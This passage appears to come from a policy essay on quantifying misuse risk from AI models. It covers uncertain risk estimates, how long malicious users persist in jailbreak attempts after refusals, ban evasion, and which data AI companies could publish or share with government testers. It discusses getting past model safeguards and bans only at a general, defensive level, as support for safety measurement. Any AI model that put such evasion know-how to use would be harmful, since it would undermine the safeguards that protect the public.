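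Past behaviour also may not predict how people will treat a stronger model, which may attract more determined and more skilled attackers. Records from older models are therefore better treated as a starting point than as a cautious estimate. Updating the estimate after release helps, but the risk in the first weeks is still uncertain. Limiting access at first, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced hacking abilities, reduces the danger during that time, although trusted testers won't show how malicious users behave.

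A figure such as 0.0015 successes a year can also give false confidence, because it looks scientific even if half of its inputs are guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that a developer who chooses very cautious values for every input may raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

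A risk estimate given in words still relies on guesses. Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" depends on assumptions about how many people try and how long they persist, but readers can't see those assumptions. Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute after a 1975 American study estimated the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and the regulator partly disowned it in 1979. But the study had correctly drawn attention to small failures that add up, which is how the Three Mile Island accident happened that same year.

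Estimates are probably more reliable for comparing safeguards than for measuring total risk. If a developer compares how much harm faster repairs and stricter classifiers would prevent, an error in the number of malicious users or the chance of harm affects both options equally, so the comparison can be right even if the total is wrong by a factor of 100. Errors about how much effort malicious users make don't cancel in this way, because stricter classifiers mostly stop people who give up early, while bans mostly stop those who persist. This gives developers a good reason to measure effort first.

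### What providers could publish

AI companies could replace several of these guesses with data they may already have. A breakdown of attempts per person, both for people who were banned and for people who stopped before a ban, would help to estimate f(t). This is the least certain of the uplift model's parts that companies can observe directly.

Companies could publish how long banned people take to return. They could estimate how many returns they miss by hiring testers to come back after a ban and counting how many the system catches.

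The share of people who give up after the first refusal would be useful, especially with the same figure for the second, fifth and tenth refusals. Companies should count people who then keep using the chatbot for other things separately from those who stop using it. They could also report how many accounts used each shared jailbreak and how long it worked before being fixed.

Publishing some of this data might help attackers. For example, a table showing which new accounts a company fails to recognise as belonging to banned users would help people evade bans. Figures on biological misuse might also cover so few people that they would identify individuals. Companies could publish broad ranges and give the details to government testers such as the AI Security Institute and CAISI.

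Company records can't show what happens after a user gets an answer. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and Sperisen recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online. They also want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. The database could narrow the range for the chance that success leads to harm, the input with the largest effect on the calculation above.

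Companies could make their estimates easier to check by publishing predictions before a release. Anthropic's expectation about public jailbreaks, for example, was specific enough for the company to compare with what happened nine months later. A developer could predict how many people will spend more than ten hours trying to get past a new model's safeguards, then publish the actual number after six months.
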